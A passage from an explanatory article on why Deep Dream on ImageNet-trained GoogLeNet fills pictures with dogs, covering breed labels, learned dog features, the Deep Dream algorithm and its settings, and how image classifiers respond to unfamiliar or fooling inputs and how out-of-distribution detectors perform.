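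If the list had a single label for dogs, the loss on that picture would already be close to zero, and further training on it would change the network very little. With 120 labels, more than two thirds of the original loss remains, and the network can remove it only by learning features that distinguish one breed from another. In Huang and colleagues' terms, the breed labels make many more dog features highly important. The dogs then resemble group A in the version of the example where A took every place.

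Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analyse training with a mathematical model in which a picture consists of small patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole class, such as the typical shape of a dog's ears. About the same number contain a feature found only in one subclass, such as a breed of dog, and the rest contain only noise. A two-layer network begins training with detectors of similar strength for every feature.

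Suppose the labels are just "cat" and "dog" and there are k breeds of dog. The common feature appears in every dog picture, but each breed's feature appears in only one in k, so the breed detectors grow about k times more slowly. Once the network can classify pictures confidently using the common features, the loss is small and the updates shrink, so the breed detectors stay weak. If each breed has its own label instead, the common feature and the breed's feature appear equally often among the pictures with that label, so both detectors grow at similar rates.

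Hong and colleagues prove that the network trained on coarse labels makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures but many on hard ones, where the common feature is missing, as in a close-up of fur. The network trained on fine labels does well on both. For ImageNet's dogs, k would be 120, so under a single "dog" label the features of any one breed would develop about 120 times more slowly than those common to all dogs.

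The proof makes the strong assumptions that the network has only two layers, the features do not overlap, and the training set contains no hard pictures. It covers accuracy and the strength of detectors, but does not predict how many units will respond to dogs.

Experiments on real photographs support the general conclusion. The team first trained a network on the full ImageNet collection and then on the usual 1,000 categories. They varied the detail of the first-stage labels by moving up the WordNet tree. The more labels the first stage had, the higher the final accuracy. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) report that a first stage with about 1,000 broad labels hardly helped, even though it used about ten times as many images as the second stage.

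More detailed labels help only up to a point. In a test on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, networks were first trained on labels of varying detail and then had to sort pictures into 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of labels in the first stage rose towards 1,000, and increased again beyond that. Giving each photograph its own label led to very high error, and random labels were the worst of the schemes compared. Labels therefore need to follow visible differences and have enough examples each. ImageNet's breed labels meet both conditions reasonably well, with about 1,250 images per breed.

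Deep Dream may have produced dogs more often than household appliances because more categories can use the same dog feature. Breed labels alone do not explain the difference, since a network that could not tell devices apart would also have a high loss. A snout detector, however, is relevant to almost all the dog pictures, or about 12% of the sample, while a feature peculiar to one kind of device is relevant to only 0.1%. To be equally useful, the device feature would have to be 120 times as important where it applies. Devices do share some features, such as screens and buttons, so the real gap must be smaller. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured usefulness only for scenes.

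### Dog features inside GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet, the InceptionV1 network, contains many dog features. An appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives as examples a unit for dog eyes in layer 4a, one for dogs on a leash in 4c and one for dog snouts in 4d. In 4e, many units distinguish between particular animal species. Olah and colleagues also report a large number of dog-related units, which they find unsurprising in a network that has to tell about a hundred breeds apart.

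One group of the network's dog-detecting units processes left-facing heads separately from right-facing ones over three layers. The units for each direction suppress their counterparts for the other, which sharpens the contrast between the two. Later units then combine both directions and respond to a head facing either way. The network could have used something much simpler, such as a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. We would expect this level of detail if dog features were unusually valuable for the network's task.

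Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar progression. Layers 4a to 4e each apply filters of several sizes in parallel branches. In four of these layers, the branch with 5×5 filters specialised in animals. Its features in 4b responded mainly to animals in particular poses or positions, and those in 4d and 4e to particular kinds of animal. In one chain, features for left-facing and right-facing animals fed into a feature for animal faces, which fed into features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs.

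None of these studies counts how many of GoogLeNet's features concern dogs. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full list, and trained the autoencoders on only the ten strongest sets of activations from each picture. This leaves out most of the background and may favour prominent subjects such as animals. The autoencoders also learned from ImageNet pictures, so it is again hard to tell whether an emphasis on certain features comes from the network or from the autoencoders.

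The network can also store more features than it has units. Layer 4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units for more important features. It causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. Width therefore limits the number of features less strictly than in the example with groups A, B and C, where each feature needed its own place.

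Because of this sharing, some dog units can respond strongly to a picture without a dog if something in it resembles part of one. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes a unit in another network's last convolutional layer that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

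## How Deep Dream turns learned features into dogs

Deep Dream changes a picture to strengthen the responses it already produces in a trained network, including the weak responses of dog units to things that only slightly resemble a dog. The network's weights, which were set during training, stay fixed. Google released the code on 1 July 2015, two weeks after its first post about the technique. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka explained in *DeepDream* (2015) that users could choose the photograph, the layer and the number of steps, or substitute a different network. Changing one of these at a time is the main way to find out what produces the dogs.

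### The procedure

Google's code is a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Caffe is the software library that runs the network, a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The notebook processes a photograph as follows.

1. Make several smaller copies of the photograph and begin with the smallest.
2. Shift the copy by a random number of pixels, so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge.
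3. Run the network as far as the chosen layer and record every activation there.
4. Calculate how each pixel affects half the sum of the squared activations, and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
5. Undo the shift and return to step 2, until the set number of changes is complete.
6. Subtract the original copy from the result to isolate the added detail. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy and return to step 2. Stop after the full-size picture.

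| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Layer | inception_4c/output, the fifth of nine Inception layers |
| Picture sizes | 4, each 1.4 times larger than the one before |
| Changes at each size | 10 |
| Random shift | Up to 32 pixels in each direction |
| Average change to a colour value | 1.5 each time, on a scale from 0 to 255 |

The program therefore changes the picture 40 times, and an average colour value can move by at most about 60. The notebook's sample photograph of clouds measures 1,024 by 575 pixels, and its smallest copy about 373 by 210. A unit in layer 4c responds to a fixed area of pixels, which covers more of the scene in a small copy. Detail from the smallest copy is 2.7 times larger in the finished picture, so the same units can produce one large head and many small ones.

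The random shifts help make the results recognisable. *Feature Visualization* explains that freely adjusting pixels to raise an activation usually produces fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly but that looks like nothing to a person. Shifting the picture before each change suppresses this noise. *Feature Visualization* credits the 2015 work with introducing both the shifts and the multiple sizes. Without them, the same network and layer might produce no visible dogs.

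### Why a faint pattern grows

Write x for the pixels and aⱼ(x) for the activation of unit j in the chosen layer. Deep Dream raises

J(x) = ½ Σⱼ aⱼ(x)²

and the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, is

∇J(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(x) ∇aⱼ(x)

Here ∇aⱼ is the change in the pixels that raises unit j's activation fastest. The formula multiplies it by the unit's current activation, so a unit at 2 has twice the weight of a unit at 1, and a unit at 0 has none. If the Google team had used the plain sum of the activations, strong and faint responses would have had equal weight. In the notebook, a single line of code applies this weighting by copying the layer's activations to where their gradient is stored.

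Each change to the picture raises the activations, which then have more weight in the next change. In an example from Mordvintsev and colleagues, a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one, so the network recognizes the bird more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears.

The number of units matters too. Suppose that a picture contains a pattern, such as a snout, at strength s, and that k identical units respond to it, each with activation s. These units contribute ½ks² to J, and the slope of this with respect to s is ks. If each change to the picture adds 0.05 times the slope, the new strength is

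s + 0.05ks = (1 + 0.05k)s

| Units that respond to the pattern | Growth per change | Growth after 5 changes | Growth after 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 1.25 times | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
| 15 | 1.75 times | 16 times | about 270 times |

Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog units in one layer of a different ImageNet network. A pattern with 15 units can start at a hundredth the strength of a pattern with one unit and still overtake it on the tenth change. The excess of dogs in the output can therefore be much larger than the excess of dog units in the network.

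Real dog units respond to different breeds and parts of the body, so a given snout activates some of them strongly and others hardly at all, and the true advantage must be smaller than the table suggests. The example also leaves out the notebook's step of rescaling every change to the same average size. With that step, growth of 270 times is impossible, but patterns still compete for a share of each change. If two patterns start at equal strength, the one with 15 units receives 15 times as much of the first change as the one with a single unit, and its share increases from there.

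A third simplification is that the activations rise in proportion to the pattern. If a whole layer worked like this, its activations would be a matrix A times the pixels x, and the gradient of J would be AᵀAx. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) shows that gradient ascent on J, with the length of x held fixed, settles on the direction that A amplifies most. Almost any photograph would then turn into the same pattern. The paper warns against extending a related result about linear networks to nonlinear ones. GoogLeNet is nonlinear, so it can have many points where the ascent settles, and the photograph affects which one Deep Dream approaches.

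The notebook demonstrates this by applying Deep Dream 100 times in a row, enlarging the picture by about 5% after each round. By the end, the frame covers a strip of the original photograph only about six pixels wide, and according to the notebook, random noise works equally well as a starting point. Some patterns still appear more often than others. The notebook compares this to basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that all lead to the same result.

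McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*, call this tendency "layer bias" and caution that the pictures do not show everything a layer can detect. For example, the default layer, 4c, has units for palm trees, wheels and houses as well as for dogs on leashes, according to the *Feature Visualization — Appendix*. A picture full of dogs is therefore poor evidence that most of the layer's units detect dogs.

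### Changing the training data

The patterns that Deep Dream adds come from features that the network learned in order to recognise objects, as Suzuki (2026) points out in *Beyond the reducing valve*. If the dogs come from ImageNet, a network trained on different photographs should produce other patterns.

The most informative comparison uses a GoogLeNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, because the network's design and the Deep Dream procedure stay the same. Mordvintsev and colleagues ran this network on random noise, so the content could not have come from a starting photograph, and got pictures that look like fantastic architecture. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes the typical results as arches and windows. In an interview, *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019), Mordvintsev likewise contrasted the dogs and birds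 of ImageNet with the buildings and landscapes of Places.

A student-style walk-through, *deep dreaming with google* (2015), compares the ImageNet and Places versions at particular layers. The ImageNet version added dogs to a photograph of the Swarthmore College campus at the pooling step after layer 3b, where the Places version produced different features. The walk-through shows six layers for each network, but only two of those layers appear in both sets. *Investigation of Different Nets and Layers* has overviews of every layer of both networks.

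All these comparisons depend on people looking at pictures, and none of the works reports how often each kind of object appeared. Still, the contrast is so large that the training data probably do determine what Deep Dream can add. Places differs from ImageNet in both its photographs and its labels, so the comparisons cannot separate the effect of having many pictures of dogs from that of having 120 breed labels. One could test this directly by training GoogLeNet twice on the same ImageNet photographs, once with the breed labels and once with a single label for dogs, and comparing the Deep Dream results.

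Deep Dream images also seem to reflect the training data when networks are trained on other datasets, but the evidence is weaker. McCaig and colleagues obtained car parts from a network trained on the Comprehensive Cars dataset, though they show only one picture. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he trained his own models to escape from what he called "PuppySlug territory". One model, trained on album covers with "skull" among its categories, tended to turn faces into skulls.

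The maker of *JWF2NET* trained the standard GoogLeNet further on 20,000 images of fractals, for about 200,000 iterations, and Deep Dream then produced fractal flowers. We would expect this from the retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which units that had detected dogs came to detect waterfalls and other things. But the result is anecdotal, because the maker wanted fractals, discarded a failed first version and chose which pictures to publish. Tyka, who co-wrote the original post, nevertheless wrote in *Deepdream/Inceptionism*, a survey of the first month's work, that training on new data was the way to get more out of Deep Dream.

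### Changing the layer or the objective

Choosing a different layer can also keep dogs out of Deep Dream's images without any new training. In the notebook, using a step inside layer 3b instead of the default strengthened edges and textures, which made the clouds look like an impressionist painting.

Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2017) made the best-controlled comparison of layers in *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*. They applied Deep Dream to one scene, making 32 changes at each of three sizes, and varied only the layer. An early layer, conv2, produced geometric patterns. The output of layer 3b produced parts of objects, and a step in layer 4d produced more complete and recognisable objects. *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) repeats the exercise with a later network, InceptionV3, and a picture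 of the Aztec sun stone. One layer filled the stone with spheres.

These experiments keep the training data fixed, so the share of dogs in ImageNet cannot explain the differences between layers. Dogs appear only when the chosen layer has features complex enough to form them. The boundary between simpler and more complex layers is not sharp, since a pair of eyes appeared in the Swarthmore photograph from an early step in layer 3b. Each experiment includes only a few pictures, so neither shows what proportion of photographs would produce dogs at a given layer.

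The user can also change the result by supplying another picture as a guide, such as the picture of flowers in the notebook. For each position in the photograph, the program finds the position in the guide with the most similar activations. To measure similarity, it multiplies the two sets of activations unit by unit and adds up the products. It then uses the guide's activations, instead of the photograph's own, as the weights in the gradient. A unit that responds faintly to the photograph can therefore have a large effect if it responds strongly to the guide.

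McCaig and colleagues tried several guide images. With a butterfly as the guide, a lower layer produced grids in black, orange and yellow, while a higher layer produced wings and limbs. With a bee, the program added yellow fuzz, dark eyes and dangling legs to a portrait, but also dog faces. A guide can change the weight of the network's features but cannot supply new ones. The bee image may itself have activated some dog units, since bees and dogs both have dark eyes and a fuzzy surface.

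Klingemann also switched off some activations, a technique he called "neural lobotomy", and reported interesting textures. In principle, this technique could show directly which units produce the dogs. An experimenter would switch off the dog units, run Deep Dream on a fixed set of photographs, and compare the results with those from switching off the same number of other units. In the interview, Klingemann does not say which units he chose or whether the dogs disappeared.

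### Do dogs have an advantage besides their numbers?

*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* accepts that the number of dog pictures matters but adds a second explanation, that animals share parts such as eyes while household objects have little in common. The essay also notes that Deep Dream often produces buildings and vehicles, which have many categories in the ILSVRC list, but very few people, for whom the list has only three categories.

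This explanation fits the worked example well, because a shared part such as an eye could activate many units at once. But it predicts an excess of animals in general, and does less to explain why dogs should outnumber other animals. Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev made one of his earliest pictures from a photograph of a cat and a beagle, using only the part with the cat. In the result, the cat had two pairs of eyes on its head, another pair on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. Cats and dogs share eyes and fur, so shared parts alone would not favour the dog. Miller attributes the result to the network's training, which included more dogs than cats. This is suggestive evidence, but it comes from a single picture.

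Deep Dream may produce so many dog faces and so few whole bodies because dogs' bodies vary so much in shape. A July 2015 article from Rhizome, a digital-art organisation, points to a team in the 2012 dog-breed task that found bodies too variable to detect reliably. The team's program instead looked for heads by searching for the circles formed by eyes and noses. People designed that program by hand, so it shows that heads are a useful clue that a dog is present, but not that GoogLeNet relied on them as heavily.

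Deep Dream's way of changing pixels can also make a feature look more dog-like than it is. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in layer 4a whose optimised picture resembled the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the other pictures generated for the same unit had no eyes. Photographs that activated the unit confirmed that it responded mainly to the texture of fur, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Some of the faces in Deep Dream's pictures may therefore come from units that detect fur or curves, which a count of dog detectors would miss.

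### The starting picture

The photograph influences what appears and where. McCaig and colleagues observed that features grow first in places that already contain something similar. For example, a layer that responds to arcs strengthens the curves around a person's eyes before it affects the rest of the face. After many changes, every region contains some strongly activating feature, whatever was there at first.

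Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. These examples are hard to interpret because the post does not identify the network behind each one, and according to the notebook, many of the post's pictures came from a network trained on the Places dataset. The towers could therefore reflect the training data as much as the horizon. A proper test would run one network, with fixed settings, on many photographs of horizons and many of leaves.

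Animals such as dogs probably appear faster in photographs of clouds or fur, since both have soft textures and irregular curves. But this would not explain why the same procedure produces buildings, even from noise, when the network was trained on the Places dataset.

### Which pictures people made and shared

Most people saw Deep Dream through pictures that someone had chosen. The released notebook used the ImageNet network and layer 4c by default. Installing the software was difficult, so within about a month at least six websites offered to process people's photographs, according to Tyka's survey. Users who wanted striking results also had a reason to prefer higher layers. Suzuki and colleagues say they chose a high layer to make dramatic and vivid hallucinations more likely.

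The dog pictures may then have spread further because people enjoyed them. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* describes the pictures from networks trained on places and cars as less evocative, and raises the question of whether Deep Dream would have become so popular without its animals. Mordvintsev told Bailey in 2019 that he had since found a wide range of other patterns in the same network by being more selective about what to strengthen. Dogs are therefore probably more common in the pictures that circulated in 2015 than in the network's output as a whole.

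Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the cat picture Mordvintsev made before the code was public already had dog features. But he chose which pictures to show colleagues, and nobody has an unselected sample from that period to measure the effect of selection.

Viewers also help create the animals they see. In *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015), the artist Memo Akten argues that the program produces patterns that are partly like a puppy and partly like a slug, and that people complete the "puppy-slug" in their own minds. Evans's example of meatballs that became dog heads shows that a small change can be enough, because the original and altered pictures look very similar from a distance.

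To measure fairly how often Deep Dream produces dogs, researchers would need to run it on a fixed set of photographs with several networks and layers, keep every result, and ask people to name what they see without telling them which network made it. Another ImageNet classifier would be a poor substitute for these people, because it learned from the same 120 dog breeds and could detect dogs in the pictures for the same reason that Deep Dream put them there.

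## What a classifier answers when the input is unfamiliar

Deep Dream uses activations inside a network rather than the network's final output. Most people who use a classifier see only that output, which can be misleading when the picture shows something that wasn't in the training set.

The last layer of a classifier gives each label a score, which can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for K labels are z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

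pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the list has no entry for "none of these". The formula also uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. A picture that matches every label badly can therefore get the same probabilities as one that matches a label well.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose only labels are "car" and "truck". It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog has some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Its training didn't require it to learn features that distinguish dogs from vehicles.

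### How the training shares affect the answer

A classifier's probabilities also depend on how common each label was in training. Bayes' rule expresses the probability of label y, given the picture x, as

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

Here P(x|y) measures how typical picture x is of label y, and P(y) is the label's share of the data. Training with cross-entropy pushes the network's output towards P(y|x) for the training set, so the output depends on each label's share of that set. These shares are the training prior, the probability of each label before the picture is taken into account.

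If the labels have different shares where people use the model, its probabilities will be wrong even if it learned perfectly. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a correction that needs no retraining. Multiply each label's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is easiest to write with odds, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

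new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose 12% of the training images showed dogs, and the model gives a new picture a 60% probability of showing a dog, which is odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The prior odds in training were 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. If only 1% of the pictures people now give the model show dogs, the new prior odds are 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.0101/0.136, or about 0.111, which is a probability of 10%.

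The picture is equally strong evidence for a dog in both settings. Such a picture is 11 times as likely to appear among pictures of dogs as among other pictures, so a dog is the more likely answer when 12% of pictures show dogs, but not when 1% do.

The correction assumes that each class looks the same in the old and new data. For "dog" against "not dog", the mix of breeds and the mix of non-dog subjects must therefore stay the same. Cartoons of dogs would break the assumption for a model trained on photographs.

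The new shares are often unknown, so Saerens and colleagues also give a way to estimate them from unlabelled data. The program starts with the training shares and corrects the model's output for every new example. It averages the corrected probabilities to get new estimates of the shares, then repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

The researchers tested this procedure on artificial data with two classes, using networks trained on equal numbers of each. When the first class made up only 10% of the test data, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when the researchers supplied the true shares. When the classes were equally common in the test data too, accuracy barely changed. Logit adjustment can build a similar correction into training.

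No such correction helps with a picture from outside the list, because it only moves probability from one wrong answer to another.

### Drift towards the training shares

The prior has the most influence when the picture gives the network little useful information. Kang and colleagues propose that this tends to happen with unfamiliar inputs, so predictions drift towards a default output. They call this output the optimal constant solution because no other fixed output has a lower average loss on the training set.

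The loss formula shows why a classifier defaults to the label mix of its training set. If label k has share πₖ and the network always gives it probability qₖ, the average cross-entropy loss is −Σₖ πₖ ln qₖ, which is lowest when every qₖ equals πₖ. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and 10% show dogs. Always answering 90% cat gives an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for 50% and 0.47 for 99%.

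The team trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | Photographs with noise and other artificial damage |
| ImageNet, reduced to 200 classes | Sketches, and versions in other artistic styles |
| OfficeHome, product pictures of furniture | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
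| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| SkinLesionPixels, close-up images of skin | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

The researchers measured how strange a test set was by training a simple second classifier to distinguish its images from the training images. The strangeness score is the average probability this classifier assigns to the label "test set" on the test images. A score of 0.5 means it cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The second classifier used features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

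As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant solution. The pattern held for several network designs and for three loss functions, including two used to predict numbers. Some networks predicted both a number and its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew as inputs became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

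Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the strangeness score can be high even for familiar inputs. A test set of only the night-time photographs from the training set, for example, would get a high score because it is easy to tell apart from the full training set. The result for Amazon reviews is also less convincing than the others, because the team kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Wrong answers tend to be less confident anyway, which would put them closer to the constant solution.

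### Why the output drifts

The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar pictures produce weaker signals inside the network. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to a limited set of activation combinations that are common in the training pictures. An unfamiliar picture produces other combinations, so the multiplication gives smaller results. The next layer then receives smaller inputs, and the signal weakens further.

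By the last layers, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every picture. Kang and colleagues checked this by calculating a network's output with the signal in one of its final layers set to zero. The result closely matched the constant solution. They found the same trends in a network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches and artistic versions.

Their mathematical analysis covers a simplified network with two classes and inputs of limited size. When a network of this kind is deep and wide, training makes each weight matrix respond strongly to essentially one direction. If the signal misses that direction in any layer, the final output is small. The researchers expect unfamiliar pictures to miss it because training never adjusted the network for them, but the proof does not establish this.

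The drift does not always occur. When the team altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant solution, and the signals inside the network became stronger. The same happened when they gave an age-estimating network photographs of faces with scattered noise added. More noise led to higher age estimates, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Blurring the same faces produced the usual drift. A very unfamiliar picture can therefore still strongly activate a learned feature.

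### What the drift would mean for dogs

If a classifier trained on ILSVRC reverted fully to the constant solution, it would give each category a probability equal to its share of the training images, about 0.06% to 0.10%. The dog breeds would get about 12% in total, less than the roughly 17% for the 172 categories in the "devices" group. The training prior alone therefore cannot produce a picture full of dogs.

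Deep Dream also bypasses these probabilities, and it strengthens weak signals, whereas reversion happens when signals stay weak.

How finely the labels divide the photographs would still affect which label came first. With 120 separate dog breeds, each breed would get at most 0.10%, and the top label could be any of the largest categories. If the same photographs were all labelled "dog", that label would get about 12%, and every other label would get at most 0.10%. The classifier would then answer "dog" for every picture that caused full reversion, although the total probability for dogs would be the same in both cases.

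### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

Other experiments have produced confident answers to pictures that show nothing. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such pictures using AlexNet, trained on the ILSVRC photographs. Their program kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly changed one of these pictures at random, and the result replaced the kept picture in any category where it scored higher.

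When the program changed pixels independently, the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 22%, but in 45 categories the network was at least 99% confident. In a second version, the program changed a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to create regular patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88%, similar to the median for real photographs, although most of the pictures were unrecognisable.

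The patterns contained features of the categories the classifier assigned to them. The picture for "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many pictures repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. Seemingly, a few distinguishing features can be enough for a confident answer, even when the rest of the object is missing.

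Some of these features were common to different networks. Nguyen and colleagues also made pictures for GoogLeNet, the network used in Deep Dream. AlexNet gave 21% of these pictures the same top label as GoogLeNet, far more than would match by chance with 1,000 possible labels.

Dogs and cats were among the hardest categories to fake. One explanation the researchers offer is that the network learned these animals better because it had more training images and more units for them. The other is that softmax divides probability among similar breeds, so a picture can't score highly as a Japanese spaniel if it looks equally like a Blenheim spaniel. If a pattern matches ten breeds equally well, none can get more than 10%, even if the network gives dogs as a whole nearly 100%.

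### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that extreme confidence is unavoidable for some inputs. They multiplied every pixel value of a picture x by a number α and analyzed the result as α grows.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
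2. As α increases, the scaled picture αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the score for label k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The label with the largest vₖ·x gains on all the others at a constant rate.
4. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so the probability of that label approaches 1.

For example, if there are only two labels and their scores differ by 0.5α, the higher-scoring label has a probability of 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every starting picture, provided no two labels have identical weights in the region.

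Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because real images have a maximum brightness and cannot be scaled up without limit. But they also scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. For each of four networks with ordinary training, confidence remained above 95% on at least 98.7% of these images.

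They also measured the average probability of the top label on several kinds of unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The last row gives the value for full reversion.

| Test pictures | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | 94.9% | 75.1% |
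| Images from the other CIFAR collection | 76.4% | 56.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 59.2% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 100% |
| Full reversion | 10% | 1% |

### How both findings can hold

The table supports both sides. Confidence is lower on every ordinary kind of unfamiliar picture than on familiar ones, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it is far higher than it would be if the classifier had fully reverted to the constant solution. A classifier that assigns 74% probability to one of its ten animal and vehicle classes when shown a classroom has moved towards that solution but is still badly overconfident.

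Kang and colleagues mostly averaged their results over collections of pictures that nobody had designed to mislead the network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues searched for the most confident mistakes they could find. Many such mistakes can exist without affecting the average for ordinary photographs.

Distance from the training data also means different things in the two theories. Hein and colleagues move away from the data by increasing the pixel values, which eventually makes the differences between scores grow. The theory behind the drift limits the size of the input and applies to signals that lie outside the directions the network learned.

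How strange a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to the network's confidence. Noise looks less like a CIFAR-10 photograph than a picture of a classroom does, yet the CIFAR-10 network was more confident about the noise. Confidence depends more on how strongly the picture activates the features that separate one label from another. Deep Dream also changes a picture to increase activations, as the search for fooling pictures does.

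### Declining to answer

A classifier can decline to label unfamiliar pictures if it has an option to abstain. Kang and colleagues used the drift toward average predictions by training networks to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for the correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, which is less than the 0 for abstaining. A network whose predictions revert to these averages on unfamiliar pictures will therefore abstain.

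On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. They also earned more reward than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained because abstaining had never been the correct label in training. The researchers do not present this approach as the best available method.

A more common approach adds a detector to an existing classifier. The detector calculates a score for each picture and rejects pictures that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the probability the classifier assigns to its top label. Other scores measure how close the classifier's internal features for a picture are to its features for the training images.

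Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Another measure is the share of unfamiliar pictures the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

Detectors that use only the classifier's output do poorly by the second measure. When Li and colleagues tested these detectors on 14 models trained on ImageNet, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar. A detector that accepts 60% of them will reject 4, along with about 50 of the 990 familiar images, so more than nine in ten of its rejections will be mistakes.

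Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure uncertainty about the label rather than unfamiliarity. An ImageNet photograph that shows two listed objects makes a classifier uncertain, even though it is a familiar kind of picture. The detectors separated such photographs from images of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The models were also as confident about striped textures, which are not on the list, as about familiar images.

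Looking at internal features does not help detect unfamiliar inputs if the network never learned the relevant features. In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network represented dogs much like cats. Larger models trained on more data learn more of the useful features, but the improvement is slow.

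### How well detectors worked in 2026

Detectors are much better at recognizing unfamiliar pictures when those pictures differ more from the familiar ones. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that ReAct, a detector that limits unusually high activations, had an AUROC of about 73% and 82% on two test sets of classes similar to ImageNet's, and between 91% and 95% on three more distant ones, using a standard ImageNet network. *Catalyst* (2026) introduced a detector that considerably reduced errors on distant pictures but only marginally improved at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

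Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, testing 21 detectors on 56 networks. The networks all had the same design and were trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. The kind of unfamiliar picture accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and network for another 21%. No detector was best for every network, and several of the strongest did best on the standard network, which researchers had probably used to develop them.

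Detection of unfamiliar pictures improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard network, which was right 76% of the time, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the simplest detector partly detects the network's mistakes instead of unfamiliar pictures. Its average AUROC was 91% for separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the network had classified correctly, but 68% when the network had classified the familiar ones wrongly.

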